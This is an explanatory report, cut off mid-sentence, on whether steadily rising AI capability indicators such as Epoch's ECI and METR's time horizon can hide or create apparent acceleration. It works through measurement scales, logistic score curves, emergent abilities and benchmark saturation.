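# Can a steadily rising capability indicator conceal an accelerating trend?

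## What is a capability indicator, and what counts as acceleration?

A capability indicator is any number that people track over time as a sign of what AI systems can do, such as a test score, an index that combines many tests, or an estimate of how long a task a system can manage. Forecasters, investors and policymakers use a handful of these numbers to judge how fast AI is improving and whether the pace is changing. Two of the best-known indicators look very different when charted. The best models have "advanced linearly" since September 2024, in the words of the research institute Epoch AI, gaining 14 points a year on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task they can manage. Plotted in hours on a linear scale, that estimate curves upwards ever more steeply because it keeps doubling.

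People draw opposite conclusions about the future from these charts. A straight line suggests that next year's gain will be about as large as last year's. If a quantity doubles within a year, next year's gain will be larger than everything it has gained so far. Readers disagree even about METR's chart alone. An April 2026 feature in the Indian Express describes investors searching the chart for signs of a slowdown or a speed-up, optimists citing it as proof that human-level AI is close, and safety advocates citing it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. When the reporter asked METR's own researchers how likely it was that AI models would start a runaway process of building better AI models during 2026, their answers ranged from below 1% to around 10%.

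Part of this disagreement is about AI. Part of it comes from the charts, and from the fact that "accelerating" means several things.

### Benchmarks, the ECI and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. FrontierMath, for instance, consists of hard mathematics problems, and a model's score is the percentage it solves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that a benchmark can't distinguish a bad model from a far worse one if both score 0%, or a good model from a far better one if both score 100%. Models often move between these extremes within a few years or even months, so a single benchmark rarely covers enough time to show a change in the pace of progress.

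Epoch AI's ECI gets around this problem by combining results from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. A statistical fit estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, much as chess ratings can rank two players who have never met. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) at 150, which puts the original GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) at about 126 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, June 2026) at about 162.

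METR's measure, the time horizon, is based on how long tasks take people. METR pays skilled professionals to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks records the geometric mean of the successful completion times. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%; METR also reports an 80% version. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. By April 2026, The Indian Express was reporting a doubling time of three to four months.

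A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take people, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish much sooner than people do. The horizon summarises successes and failures across tasks, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

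### What a scale has to preserve

The type of scale determines whether any of these numbers can show an acceleration. The standard vocabulary comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the theory of scales of measurement* (1946) distinguished four types. The lowest, the nominal scale, only labels things, like the numbers on players' shirts. The other three matter here, and temperature illustrates all of them.

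Someone who can only feel that one bath is warmer than another has an ordinal scale of temperature. They can rank a cool, a warm and a hot bath, but cannot tell whether the step from cool to warm is bigger than the step from warm to hot. A Celsius thermometer provides an interval scale, on which the sizes of gaps can be compared. The step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C, and the two steps remain equal after conversion to Fahrenheit. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero on the Celsius scale is a convention. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so it is a ratio scale, on which "twice as hot" has a meaning. In kelvins, 10°C and 20°C are about 283 and 293, a difference of under 4%.

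Measuring acceleration means comparing the improvement in one period with the improvement in another, which requires at least an interval scale. An ordinal scale fixes only the order of the scores, so we can change the spacing between them and turn a straight line into almost any rising curve. Even if an ordinal indicator shows that this year's model is better than last year's, we can't use it to tell whether progress is speeding up.

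An AI benchmark score is a ratio scale for the number of problems solved, since 40 correct answers are twice as many as 20. It is a much weaker measure of the skill behind those answers. Stevens's table of scales, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, lists raw scores as ordinal and standard scores, the rescaled kind used in IQ tests, as interval, but with a question mark.

Epoch treats the ECI as an interval scale, so a 10-point gain should "in theory" be equally impressive at 100 and at 140. This relies on assumptions in the statistical fit about how scores respond to ability. Ratios of scores aren't meaningful, because they depend on the units. GPT-5 scores 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the published scale, but 46% higher in the original units that Ho and colleagues used (2.65 versus 1.81). Comparisons of gaps depend much less on the units. OpenAI's o1 lies 56% of the way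 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 in the original units and 63% of the way on the current index. The remaining difference probably comes from newer data, since Epoch refits the whole index as results arrive.

The time horizon measures task length, which has a true zero, so a four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one. This does not mean that a model with a four-hour horizon is twice as capable as a model with a two-hour horizon. According to the textbook *Introductory Statistics*, we can say that one person has twice as much of an attribute as another only if the attribute's scale has a true zero, and nobody has established a true zero for ability.

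Statisticians have argued over Stevens's scheme for decades. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that people who apply it, especially those who design statistical software, ignore both the early criticisms and later advances in data analysis. This report therefore uses the scheme only to check whether a conclusion would survive a change in the spacing of the scale, not to decide which calculations to allow. Such a change would often overturn a conclusion about acceleration.

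### Senses of "accelerating"

Progress accelerates in the simplest sense when the indicator gains more units per year, such as points or hours, than it used to. A stricter definition requires the percentage growth rate to rise, so that doublings come closer together. People also say progress has accelerated when it is faster than an earlier trend, which requires them to specify the trend and the date at which the comparison begins.

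If a time horizon measured at equal intervals goes from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and then 16, it gains 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The series accelerates in hours but not in doublings, because it doubles exactly once per interval. A series of 1, 2, 5, 16 and 64 hours accelerates by both measures, since its gains are 1, 3, 11 and 48 hours and its growth factor rises from 2 to 4. A series of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11 hours gains more hours in each interval than in the one before, but its percentage growth slows.

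One way to compare a trend with an earlier one is the slope ratio, which is the later rate of improvement divided by the earlier rate. In the table, the earlier period is the first two intervals and the later period is the last two.

| Horizon in hours | Gain per interval | Growth factor per interval | Slope ratio in hours | Slope ratio in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 1 |
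| 1, 2, 5, 16, 64 | 1, 3, 11, 48 | 2, 2.5, 3.2, 4 | 14.8 | 1.6 |
| 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 1.75, 1.57 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

Depending on the unit, the same readings can show a fourfold speed-up or none, and those in the bottom row can show a speed-up or a slowdown. A claim that "progress has doubled in speed" is therefore incomplete without a scale and an earlier period for comparison.

Researchers who work with these charts do specify both, but others often leave out the details when repeating their findings. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) took the logarithm of METR's time horizon before testing for acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so steady doubling appears as a straight line and acceleration means faster-than-exponential growth. A reader who takes "accelerated" to mean exponential growth has understood a weaker claim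 than the one Epoch tested.

Percentage growth is meaningful for hours but not for the ECI, because the ECI's zero point is arbitrary. A steady gain of 14 points a year is about 10% growth from a score of 137 but under 9% from a score of 162, so percentages would suggest a slowdown even though the yearly gain is constant. Comparing slopes avoids this problem. According to Epoch AI's guidance, the slope has no meaning as an absolute value, but a relative change in it indicates faster or slower progress.

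The choice of earlier period matters as much as the choice of unit. Epoch's straight line at 14 points a year begins with the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. For non-reasoning models, Epoch finds 6 points a year. So the ECI frontier has risen at a steady rate since September 2024, and that rate is more than twice the rate for non-reasoning models. This is not quite a before-and-after ratio, because the two types of model overlap in time. GPT-4.5, for example, dates from February 2025 but belongs to the slower line.

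In the April 2026 analysis, the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests had all sped up relative to a single straight line fitted from 2023 onwards. The fourth indicator, an index based on WeirdML, had not. WeirdML is a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the exception may reflect a lack of data. Labs may also have trained their models heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and the speed-up may be partly confined to such work.

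### Two errors and two links

Even with the scale and the earlier period settled, an indicator can mislead in two ways. It can hide a real speed-up by climbing at its old rate while ability improves faster than before. It can also create an apparent speed-up if the way it was built makes the chart steepen while ability improves steadily. Recent results leave open which of these is happening. METR found in November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, whereas Epoch's public line stayed straight over much of the same period.

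We can call either of these an error only if we say what the indicator is supposed to track. A pupil's mark in a mathematics exam is evidence of mathematical skill, and that skill is evidence of whether the pupil will make a good engineer. Charts of AI progress depend on the same two links, from the score to the skill it measures and from that skill to whatever we care about, such as useful work, scientific discovery or danger.

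AI developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, which raises its scores more than its skill. Epoch AI accepts that the ECI will then overestimate some models. A constant amount of tuning would barely distort the trend, because it would raise every model's score by a similar amount. If tuning intensified from year to year, however, the chart would steepen with no matching change in skill.

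Even when an indicator measures skill perfectly, the consequences may not rise in proportion to skill. If a job has 20 independent steps that must all go right, and a model's reliability on each step rises evenly from 90% to 93%, 96% and 99%, its chance of finishing the job rises from 12% to 23%, 44% and 82%. The gains are 11, 21 and 38 percentage points. A chart of reliability per step would be straight, but an employer counting finished jobs would see a sharp acceleration. In other kinds of work, the gains may shrink as skill rises, if most of the value comes from reaching a modest level of competence. Epoch AI also acknowledges that a linear index does not imply that other things people care about rise linearly with it.

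Both links usually preserve the order of models. A model that scores much higher is probably more skilled, and a more skilled model is probably more useful. Preserving the sizes of the gaps between models is a much stronger condition, and nobody has shown that both links meet it for any of the indicators above.

METR warns against reading an eight-hour time horizon as the ability to automate jobs. Its tasks come from a few technical fields, have clear success criteria, and require little of the background knowledge that an employee builds up over time. METR's productivity studies also suggest that the time horizon can be only loosely connected to practical benefit. As The Indian Express recounts, a randomised trial that METR reported in 2025 found that software developers were 19% slower with AI tools, although they believed they were about 20% faster. A follow-up in early 2026 put the true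 effect at a speed-up of probably around 20%. This change is in the same direction as the rising time horizon, but two estimates are too few to show whether the benefit to developers is growing steadily, accelerating with the horizon, or following some other path.

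## Why does the same progress look straight on one chart and curved on another?

The ECI and METR's time horizon have different shapes mainly because the ECI behaves like the logarithm of the horizon. Steady doubling looks like a steep curve on a linear scale and a straight line on a logarithmic one, so the same series of models can produce both shapes. Epoch's researchers checked this relationship when they built the first version of their index, and we can use their formula to redraw either chart in the other's units.

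### Converting one chart into the other

Ho and colleagues started from the models for which METR had published a time horizon. They fitted a straight line from each model's estimated capability to the logarithm of its horizon, using about 60% of the models, chosen at random, and kept the rest to check the line. With capability C in the index's original units and the horizon in minutes, they obtained

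$$\text{horizon} = e^{3.69C - 4.58}$$

The fit has an R² of 0.85, so capability accounts for about 85% of the variation in the log horizon. The fit converts GPT-5's capability of 2.65 units to a horizon of 181 minutes, about a third longer than the 137 minutes METR measured.

Under this formula, every extra 0.19 units of capability doubles the horizon. The best models had gained 0.55 units a year, and

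$$e^{3.69 \times 0.55} \approx 7.6$$

so the horizon grew about 7.6-fold a year, which is a doubling roughly every four months. (The main text of the paper gives about five months, but the calculation in its footnote gives four.) The 95% confidence interval for the yearly gain, 0.45 to 0.67 units, corresponds to doubling times between 5.0 and 3.4 months. On today's ECI, which uses smaller units and so has larger numbers, one doubling would be worth about 4.5 points if the old conversion still holds.

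A straight ECI line therefore implies exponential growth in the horizon. We would expect a single steady trend to produce both Epoch's line and METR's curve, so the difference in shape doesn't show that the index has missed a speed-up.

The uncertainty in a forecast also looks different in the two units. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and forecast a capability of about 4.4 units, which corresponds to a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that interval is more than eleven times the bottom when measured in weeks, but in capability units the interval is only about 0.66 wide, a little over a year of progress at the trend rate.

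The logarithm appears because the two organisations use almost the same statistical model, as Gregory Lewis points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha(C - D))$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any gap into a score between 0 and 1, and α sets how steeply the score rises with capability. METR assumes that a model's chance of success depends on the gap between the logarithm of its horizon, h, and the logarithm of the time, t, that the task takes a human:

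$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\alpha(\log h - \log t))$$

The logarithm of the time horizon, log h, has the same role in METR's model as capability has in Epoch's. METR reports h rather than log h, so on a linear scale its chart shows the exponential of an ability score.

We can see the relationship without fitting either statistical model. METR runs every AI model on its whole set of tasks, and Lewis found that the percentage of tasks completed, plotted over time, looks much like the log horizon. About 6 percentage points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. A model that completes 70% of the tasks instead of 50% has gained 20 points, or a little over three doublings. Its horizon is therefore about ten times as long, though most people would probably not call a rise from 50% to 70% a tenfold improvement.

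Even with an R² of 0.85, the two measures can differ in detail. Models improved on both, and two series with strong upward trends will correlate even if they differ in individual months. The ECI did better than most single benchmarks. Among the 18 with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. The logit of the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, reached 0.75, and FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. The error for GPT-5 is 0.4 of a doubling, or between one and two months of progress at the trend rate. The conversion is good enough to compare the broad shape of the two charts, but a bend that lasted only a few months could easily appear in one and not the other.

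### How a change of scale bends a line

A short calculation shows how much of a curve can come from the scale. Let x(t) be the best model's score at time t on one scale, and let y = f(x(t)) be its score on another. If f always rises, both scales put the models in the same order. By the chain rule, the rate of improvement on the second scale is

$$y' = f'(x)\,x'$$

and differentiating again gives the acceleration:

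$$y'' = f''(x)\,(x')^2 + f'(x)\,x''$$

The term with x'' carries over any acceleration on the first scale. The other term exists only because the conversion f is curved, and it is present even when x rises at a steady rate. If f curves upwards, steady progress on the first scale becomes acceleration on the second. A strong enough downward curve can cancel a speed-up on the first scale or turn it into a slowdown on the second.

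For the conversion from capability to horizon, f is an exponential, and the horizon accelerates in minutes unless

$$x'' \le -3.69\,(x')^2$$

The index would have to slow sharply to make the horizon chart straight, with its rate falling from 0.55 units a year to half that within about six months. With any milder slowdown, the horizon chart would keep getting steeper.

The table applies the formula to four imaginary paths. Each starts with a horizon of 1 hour and reaches 175 hours after four equal periods.

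| Capability gained per period | Trend in capability | Horizon in hours | Hours gained per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | Speeds up | 1, 2.1, 6.3, 28, 175 | 1.1, 4.2, 21, 148 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | Steady | 1, 3.6, 13, 48, 175 | 2.6, 9.6, 35, 127 |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 | Slows | 1, 6.3, 28, 84, 175 | 5.3, 21, 56, 91 |
| 1.03, 0.18, 0.11, 0.08 | Slows abruptly | 1, 45, 88, 132, 175 | 44, 44, 44, 44 |

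The horizon in hours grows faster and faster in each of the first three rows, including the one where the yearly gain in capability falls by more than half. In the bottom row, the horizon grows by the same number of hours each time, while the gain in capability shrinks. We can't tell from the arithmetic which measure gives the right picture of AI.

Steady progress can look curved even on a logarithmic chart. Suppose again that a job is made of independent steps, and that a model's reliability on each step, p, rises evenly from 90% to 93%, 96% and 99%. The longest job it can finish half the time has n steps, where pⁿ = 0.5. As p rises, n goes from about 7 to 10, 17 and 69, and it would be infinite at 100% reliability. The growth factors between the four values are about 1.5, 1.8 and 4.1, so n would curve upwards on a logarithmic chart although reliability per step rose in equal amounts.

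METR (2026) sees a good argument for something similar in its own measure. An artificial general intelligence, able to do any intellectual work a person can, would plausibly have an infinite time horizon. If so, the horizon must at some point start growing faster than exponentially. The formula that converts capability to horizon would then stop working, because it gives a finite horizon for every finite capability. A future upward bend in the log horizon might therefore come from approaching this limit rather than from faster progress in the underlying skill.

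Researchers had already argued over this kind of effect in the debate about "emergent" abilities. In 2022 several groups reported that language models seemed to acquire some skills abruptly. As the models grew, their scores stayed near zero and then shot up. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule could produce such jumps. If an answer has ten digits and the test gives credit only when all ten are correct, a model with probability p of getting each digit right scores p¹⁰. As p rises from 50% to 90% in steps of ten percentage points, the score goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. On a test with partial credit, the model would average five correct digits, then six, seven, eight and nine.

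Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored the arithmetic answers of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by counting wrong tokens (the small pieces of text that a model produces) instead of requiring an exact match, and the sharp jumps became gradual improvement. Exact matching corresponds to the curvature formula with f(p) = pⁿ. A jump in the exact-match score is therefore poor evidence that the underlying skill jumped. Exact matching can still be the right rule, because someone who needs the product of two numbers can't use an answer with nine of its ten digits correct.

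### Scores without a unit

If the shape of a trend depends on the scale, we need a reason to prefer one scale to another. Lizka Vaintrob argues in *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* that nobody has such a reason for most AI benchmarks. The designers of a typical benchmark choose how many tasks to include at each level of difficulty, and this choice stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. If they include many tasks at one level, a small improvement there will produce a large jump in the score.

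Her example is FrontierMath, which had 300 problems at the time. A jump of 20 percentage points would mean 60 more solved problems. A new training method might have made the model much better at mathematics, or the model might have learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems. The score would be the same either way, so we would have to look at the problems to tell which happened. Even the ranking of models is unreliable, since some models solve fewer of the easier problems than others do but more of the hardest ones.

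An index made from many benchmarks also has this problem. Lewis compares the ECI to IQ and argues that in both cases the assumptions of the statistical model fix the size of the gaps between scores. On the logistic curve, going from a score of 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability, while going from 50% to 88% counts as two. The second improvement counts as twice as large because Epoch assumed that curve, not because anyone measured the difference.

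The underlying objection comes from the psychologist Joel Michell, who argues that psychometricians, the scientists who measure mental traits, presume that traits such as intelligence are quantities, with gaps that can be compared, and build this assumption into their models instead of testing it. Lewis also reports a puzzle that Michell raised. If a test were so precise that everyone above a certain ability passed a given question and everyone below it failed, the results would rank people but not show how far apart they are, because the models infer distances from the inconsistent answers that people give near their limit. The scale would then lose its unit as the test improved, which is odd. One possible answer is that the inconsistency is not just noise, and that a person's chance of success really does rise gradually with ability.

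METR's measure seems to avoid this puzzle because its tasks come with human completion times. Even if every model had a perfectly sharp limit, we would still know whether that limit was one hour or four.

The capability index also doesn't match many people's impressions. Ho and colleagues found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the earlier step had impressed many users more. Three explanations are possible. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made that change feel smaller, or that sparse data made their estimates for old models unreliable. Lewis thinks the gaps result from the assumptions behind the index, so there was never a good reason to expect them to match anyone's impression.

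The time horizon gives stranger results if we treat it as proportional to capability. METR's estimates were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, a gain of 426 minutes. Lewis observes that on a linear scale, this one update was a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI, from the first computers to Opus 4.5. With the 80% horizon, the gain is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. Estimates in this range are very uncertain, but the same problem arises with any quantity that keeps doubling. On a logarithmic scale, the update is 1.3 doublings, which the formula above converts to about 0.24 units of capability, a little under a quarter of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

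The example shows that few people would accept hours as a linear measure of capability. It is weaker evidence that the logarithm is correct, because it only appeals to intuition. People perceive brightness and loudness roughly logarithmically, and Lewis concedes that they may judge capability the same way and so underestimate growth that really is exponential.

His alternative explanation is that the exponential growth in horizons comes from the human times used to measure them. The time a person needs may grow exponentially as tasks become harder, so a steady rise in the difficulty a model can handle would appear as repeated doubling in hours. Psychometric research gives this some support, because people's completion times usually form a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale. METR also found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers on tasks taken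 from METR's codebase, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for people with a certain skill and familiarity with the material. The same data would also fit exponential growth in capability itself, so this remains a matter of interpretation.

### Time, odds and money

Vaintrob is less worried about measures with natural units, such as METR's time horizon, the profits an AI agent earns, studies of how much faster people work with AI, and Elo ratings. Lewis disagrees because he thinks a real unit is of little use if it measures the wrong quantity. Human reaction time, for example, has an excellent unit and correlates weakly with intelligence, but nobody thinks a person who reacts twice as fast is twice as intelligent.

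Hours are a real unit of task length, but it is unclear what they represent once the horizon gets long. METR points out that all the tasks in its set are self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve working with other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project alone. METR has no tasks with repeated human interaction, so it can't tell from its data which reading is right. It also hasn't precisely defined the wider population of tasks its set is drawn from, and different reasonable ways of extending the set could produce quite different trends.

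Win odds come closer to being a natural unit of ability, at least in games. In the Bradley-Terry model, each player has a strength, and a player of strength a beats a player of strength b with probability

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

A player's strength can be measured on a ratio scale, where zero means always losing and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent. The Elo rating used in chess is a logarithm of this strength, in which 400 points mean tenfold odds and about 120 points mean a doubling. If a chess program gained 120 Elo points a year, its Elo would rise in a straight line while its strength grew exponentially. In the same way, the same progress looks linear on the ECI and exponential on the time horizon. One commenter on *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* concludes that linear progress on the ECI simply is exponential improvement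 in different units.

This reply works if every test measures ability in the same unit. In Epoch's model, however, benchmarks differ in discrimination, which is how steeply their scores rise with capability (the α in the equation above). A gain of 0.55 units multiplies the odds of success by 1.7 on a benchmark with α = 1 and by 9 on a benchmark with α = 4. The odds grow exponentially on each benchmark, but at a rate that depends on α, so there is no single growth rate for capability in general.

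Odds also depend on how well a contest separates the contestants. Lewis imagines a worker who is 10% more productive than a colleague. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will choose the better worker almost every time, while an employer who notices only differences of 50% will choose almost at random. The first employer's decisions would produce a large gap in Elo ratings and the second's a tiny one, although the workers are the same. A commenter on *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* proposes an Elo system for AI that treats each benchmark as a contest between every pair of models. The ratings would then have a clear unit, the odds that one model outscores another on a benchmark. But they would ignore the size of each win, so a model that was slightly ahead on every benchmark would look overwhelmingly superior.

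Lewis considers money the least bad option. The amount customers will pay for a better model measures how much the improvement is worth to them, which is often what we want to know, although it doesn't measure how much more capable the model is. Revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly companies adopt a product, so it can accelerate without any change in the pace of AI research. Measuring a trend in a natural unit doesn't make it safe to extrapolate either. Another commenter on the essay calculates that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its current pace, it would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

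Temperature measurement once had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so thermometers made from them disagree slightly between the points where their makers calibrated them to match. Physicists eventually found a scale that didn't depend on the liquid, after a long period of improving theory and instruments together. Lewis hopes AI could get a similar scale but doesn't expect it soon, partly because AI has few equivalents of the freezing and boiling points of water. Even the kelvin isn't the best unit for every purpose. As a commenter notes, engineers who build quantum computers find it much harder to cool something by one degree near absolute zero than near room temperature.

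### Bends that a change of scale doesn't remove

Even so, not every claim of acceleration is arbitrary. Lewis himself accepts that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in, say, the ECI raised to the 250th power. A sceptic who attributes a bend in a trend to the scale has to say which distortion of the scale would produce it, and we can then ask how large that distortion would have to be.

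The acceleration in 2024 is a good test of whether the two charts agree. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the capability of the best models and found that the rate of improvement rose in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. This is equivalent to the time horizon doubling every 3.3 months instead of every 6.4. METR had identified a possible change at around the same time, from doubling every seven months to every four, a ratio of 1.75.

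If the bend is sharp, no smooth change of scale can remove it. If f converts the original score x to the new scale, the rate on the new scale is f'(x)x'. Because f'(x) has the same value just before and just after the bend, it cancels when we divide one rate by the other, and the slope ratio there stays at 1.95. Straightening the line would require a conversion with its own sharp bend at the same capability level, about 1.7 units, which is close to Claude 3 Opus. The sceptic would have to argue that one unit above that level represents only about half as much real improvement as one unit below it. A bend spread over a year or two would be easier to attribute to the choice of scale, and we can't determine from two fitted lines how sudden the change was.

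Such a bend in the scale is plausible. Roughly the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are very short software actions, while most of the rest come from a separate set of longer problems. The horizon starts to rise faster at roughly the point where models move from one set to the other, and Lewis suggests that the longer tasks may simply separate models more sharply. He has a related worry about the ECI, because many of its benchmarks appeared at around the same time, so the two charts may agree because they share a flaw.

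The curve may also have a cause unrelated to the choice of scale. Tillman (2026), in *Two kinds of test-time scaling*, attributes the faster progress in general capabilities largely to models that use more computation while answering, mainly by writing out long chains of reasoning. Ho and colleagues also point to reasoning models. This known change in how developers build AI makes a real speed-up more believable, although the fitted bend comes several months before the first reasoning models.

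Comparing models from different developers could help separate these explanations. If the scale is responsible, each developer's progress should appear to quicken at the same level of capability, even if some reach it a year later than others. If a new training method is responsible, each developer's progress should quicken when it adopts the method, whatever level its models have reached. A chart of only the best model at each date isn't enough to tell the explanations apart, because it shows each level of capability being reached only once.

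## How does a test with a top score hide a speed-up?

On a benchmark with a top score, scores start to rise more slowly than ability well before the best models reach the maximum. Near the top, we therefore know that the scale makes progress look slower than it is, and we can calculate by how much if we assume a curve relating scores to ability.

### From ability to score

Epoch's S-shaped curve links a model's score, s, to its ability, C, on a test of difficulty D and steepness α:

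$$s = \sigma(\alpha(C - D))$$

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50%. Differentiating with respect to time gives the speed at which the score rises:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\, s(1-s)\,\frac{dC}{dt}$$

The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.16 at 80%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. The same small gain in ability therefore adds about 25 times as many points at 50% as at 99%.

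Suppose the best models score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% in five successive years. The chart is a straight line. To recover ability from the scores, we turn the curve around:

$$C - D = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

With α = 1, the yearly gains in ability are 0.41, 0.44, 0.54 and 0.81. Ability grew about twice as fast in the last year as in the first, while the score rose ten points every year.

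A sudden speed-up is also easy to miss. Suppose ability rises steadily until the best model scores 85%, and then its rate doubles. At 85%, s(1 − s) is about 0.13, roughly half its value at 50%, so the doubling only brings the score back to the points per month it gained at 50%. The chart would still bend at 85%, but we would need several readings just before and after the change to see it, and the score would soon slow down again. To keep the score rising as fast as it did at 50%, ability would have to improve at 2.8 times its original rate when the score reaches 90%, 5.3 times at 95% and 25 times at 99%.

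Below 50%, the error runs the other way. In this table, ability rises by exactly one unit per period (again with α = 1).

| Ability minus difficulty | Score | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | |
| −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 |

Up to 50%, the chart shows an eightfold acceleration that is unrelated to the pace of progress. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, have been in this range for most of the time since its release. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the best model scored 13.4% when the test came out in early 2025, and the leader in April 2026 scored 44.7%. The same improvement in ability adds about twice as many points at 44.7%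 as at 13.4%, so a steepening of the chart over that period would be weak evidence that AI progress had sped up.

Differentiating once more gives the condition under which a score keeps speeding up:

$$\frac{d^2C}{dt^2} > \alpha(2s-1)\left(\frac{dC}{dt}\right)^2$$

Below 50%, the right-hand side is negative, so the score can rise at an increasing rate even while progress in ability slows. Above 50%, ability has to accelerate to keep the chart straight. For example, if a benchmark has α = 4, the score is 80%, and ability is rising at the 0.55 capability units a year that Ho and colleagues estimated, the pace of improvement would have to be growing fast enough to double in about six months. With any smaller acceleration, the chart would flatten.

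At 0.55 units a year, the best score on such a benchmark would rise from 10% to 90% in about two years. At twice that rate it would take about one year, so a speed-up also shortens the time in which the test can show it.

We could undo the distortion by plotting ln(s/(1 − s)) instead of the score. This works well between about 20% and 80% if the true curve is close to the assumed one, but near the top it magnifies small chance differences in the score. On a test with 100 questions, going from 50 to 51 correct answers counts as 0.04 units of ability, while going from 98 to 99 counts as 0.70. A perfect score converts to infinite ability.

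### Faulty questions and lucky guesses

The highest score a model can reach is often below 100%. MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from history to genetics, has errors in about 6.5% of its questions. According to Lee, a model therefore can't score much above 93% without cheating. There is also a floor, because random guessing earns 25%. We can add both limits to the curve, with g for the guessing score and c for the highest reachable score:

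$$s = g + (c-g)\,\sigma(\alpha(C - D))$$

The value of c, the highest reachable score, can change whether progress appears to slow. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. If c were 100%, ability would have risen by 0.22 units and then by 0.17, so the second gain would be a quarter smaller. If c were 93%, the gains would be 0.47 and 0.45, which are nearly the same. Three scores from one company aren't enough to establish a trend, and Lee warns that differences between 88% and 93% could be random noise. But the calculation shows how a few per cent of bad questions can make steady progress look like a slowdown, and they could hide a modest speed-up in the same way.

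AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores, presumably because the scores stopped rising. Scores on the tests that replaced it start near the floor, where steady progress looks like acceleration. If we always followed whichever test was most popular, progress would seem to speed up, level off, and speed up again with each new test, even if ability rose at a constant rate. Researchers combine many tests into one index partly to avoid this.

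### How many benchmarks are saturated?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text-only benchmarks, many of which AI developers use in their own reports. They call a benchmark saturated if the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. They call it stagnated if the scores bunch together below that level. Reaching human performance doesn't count as saturation, since a benchmark can still separate two models that both outperform people.

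They measure how tightly the scores bunch together by comparing the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. They divide the gap by its standard error and convert the result to an index between 0 and 1:

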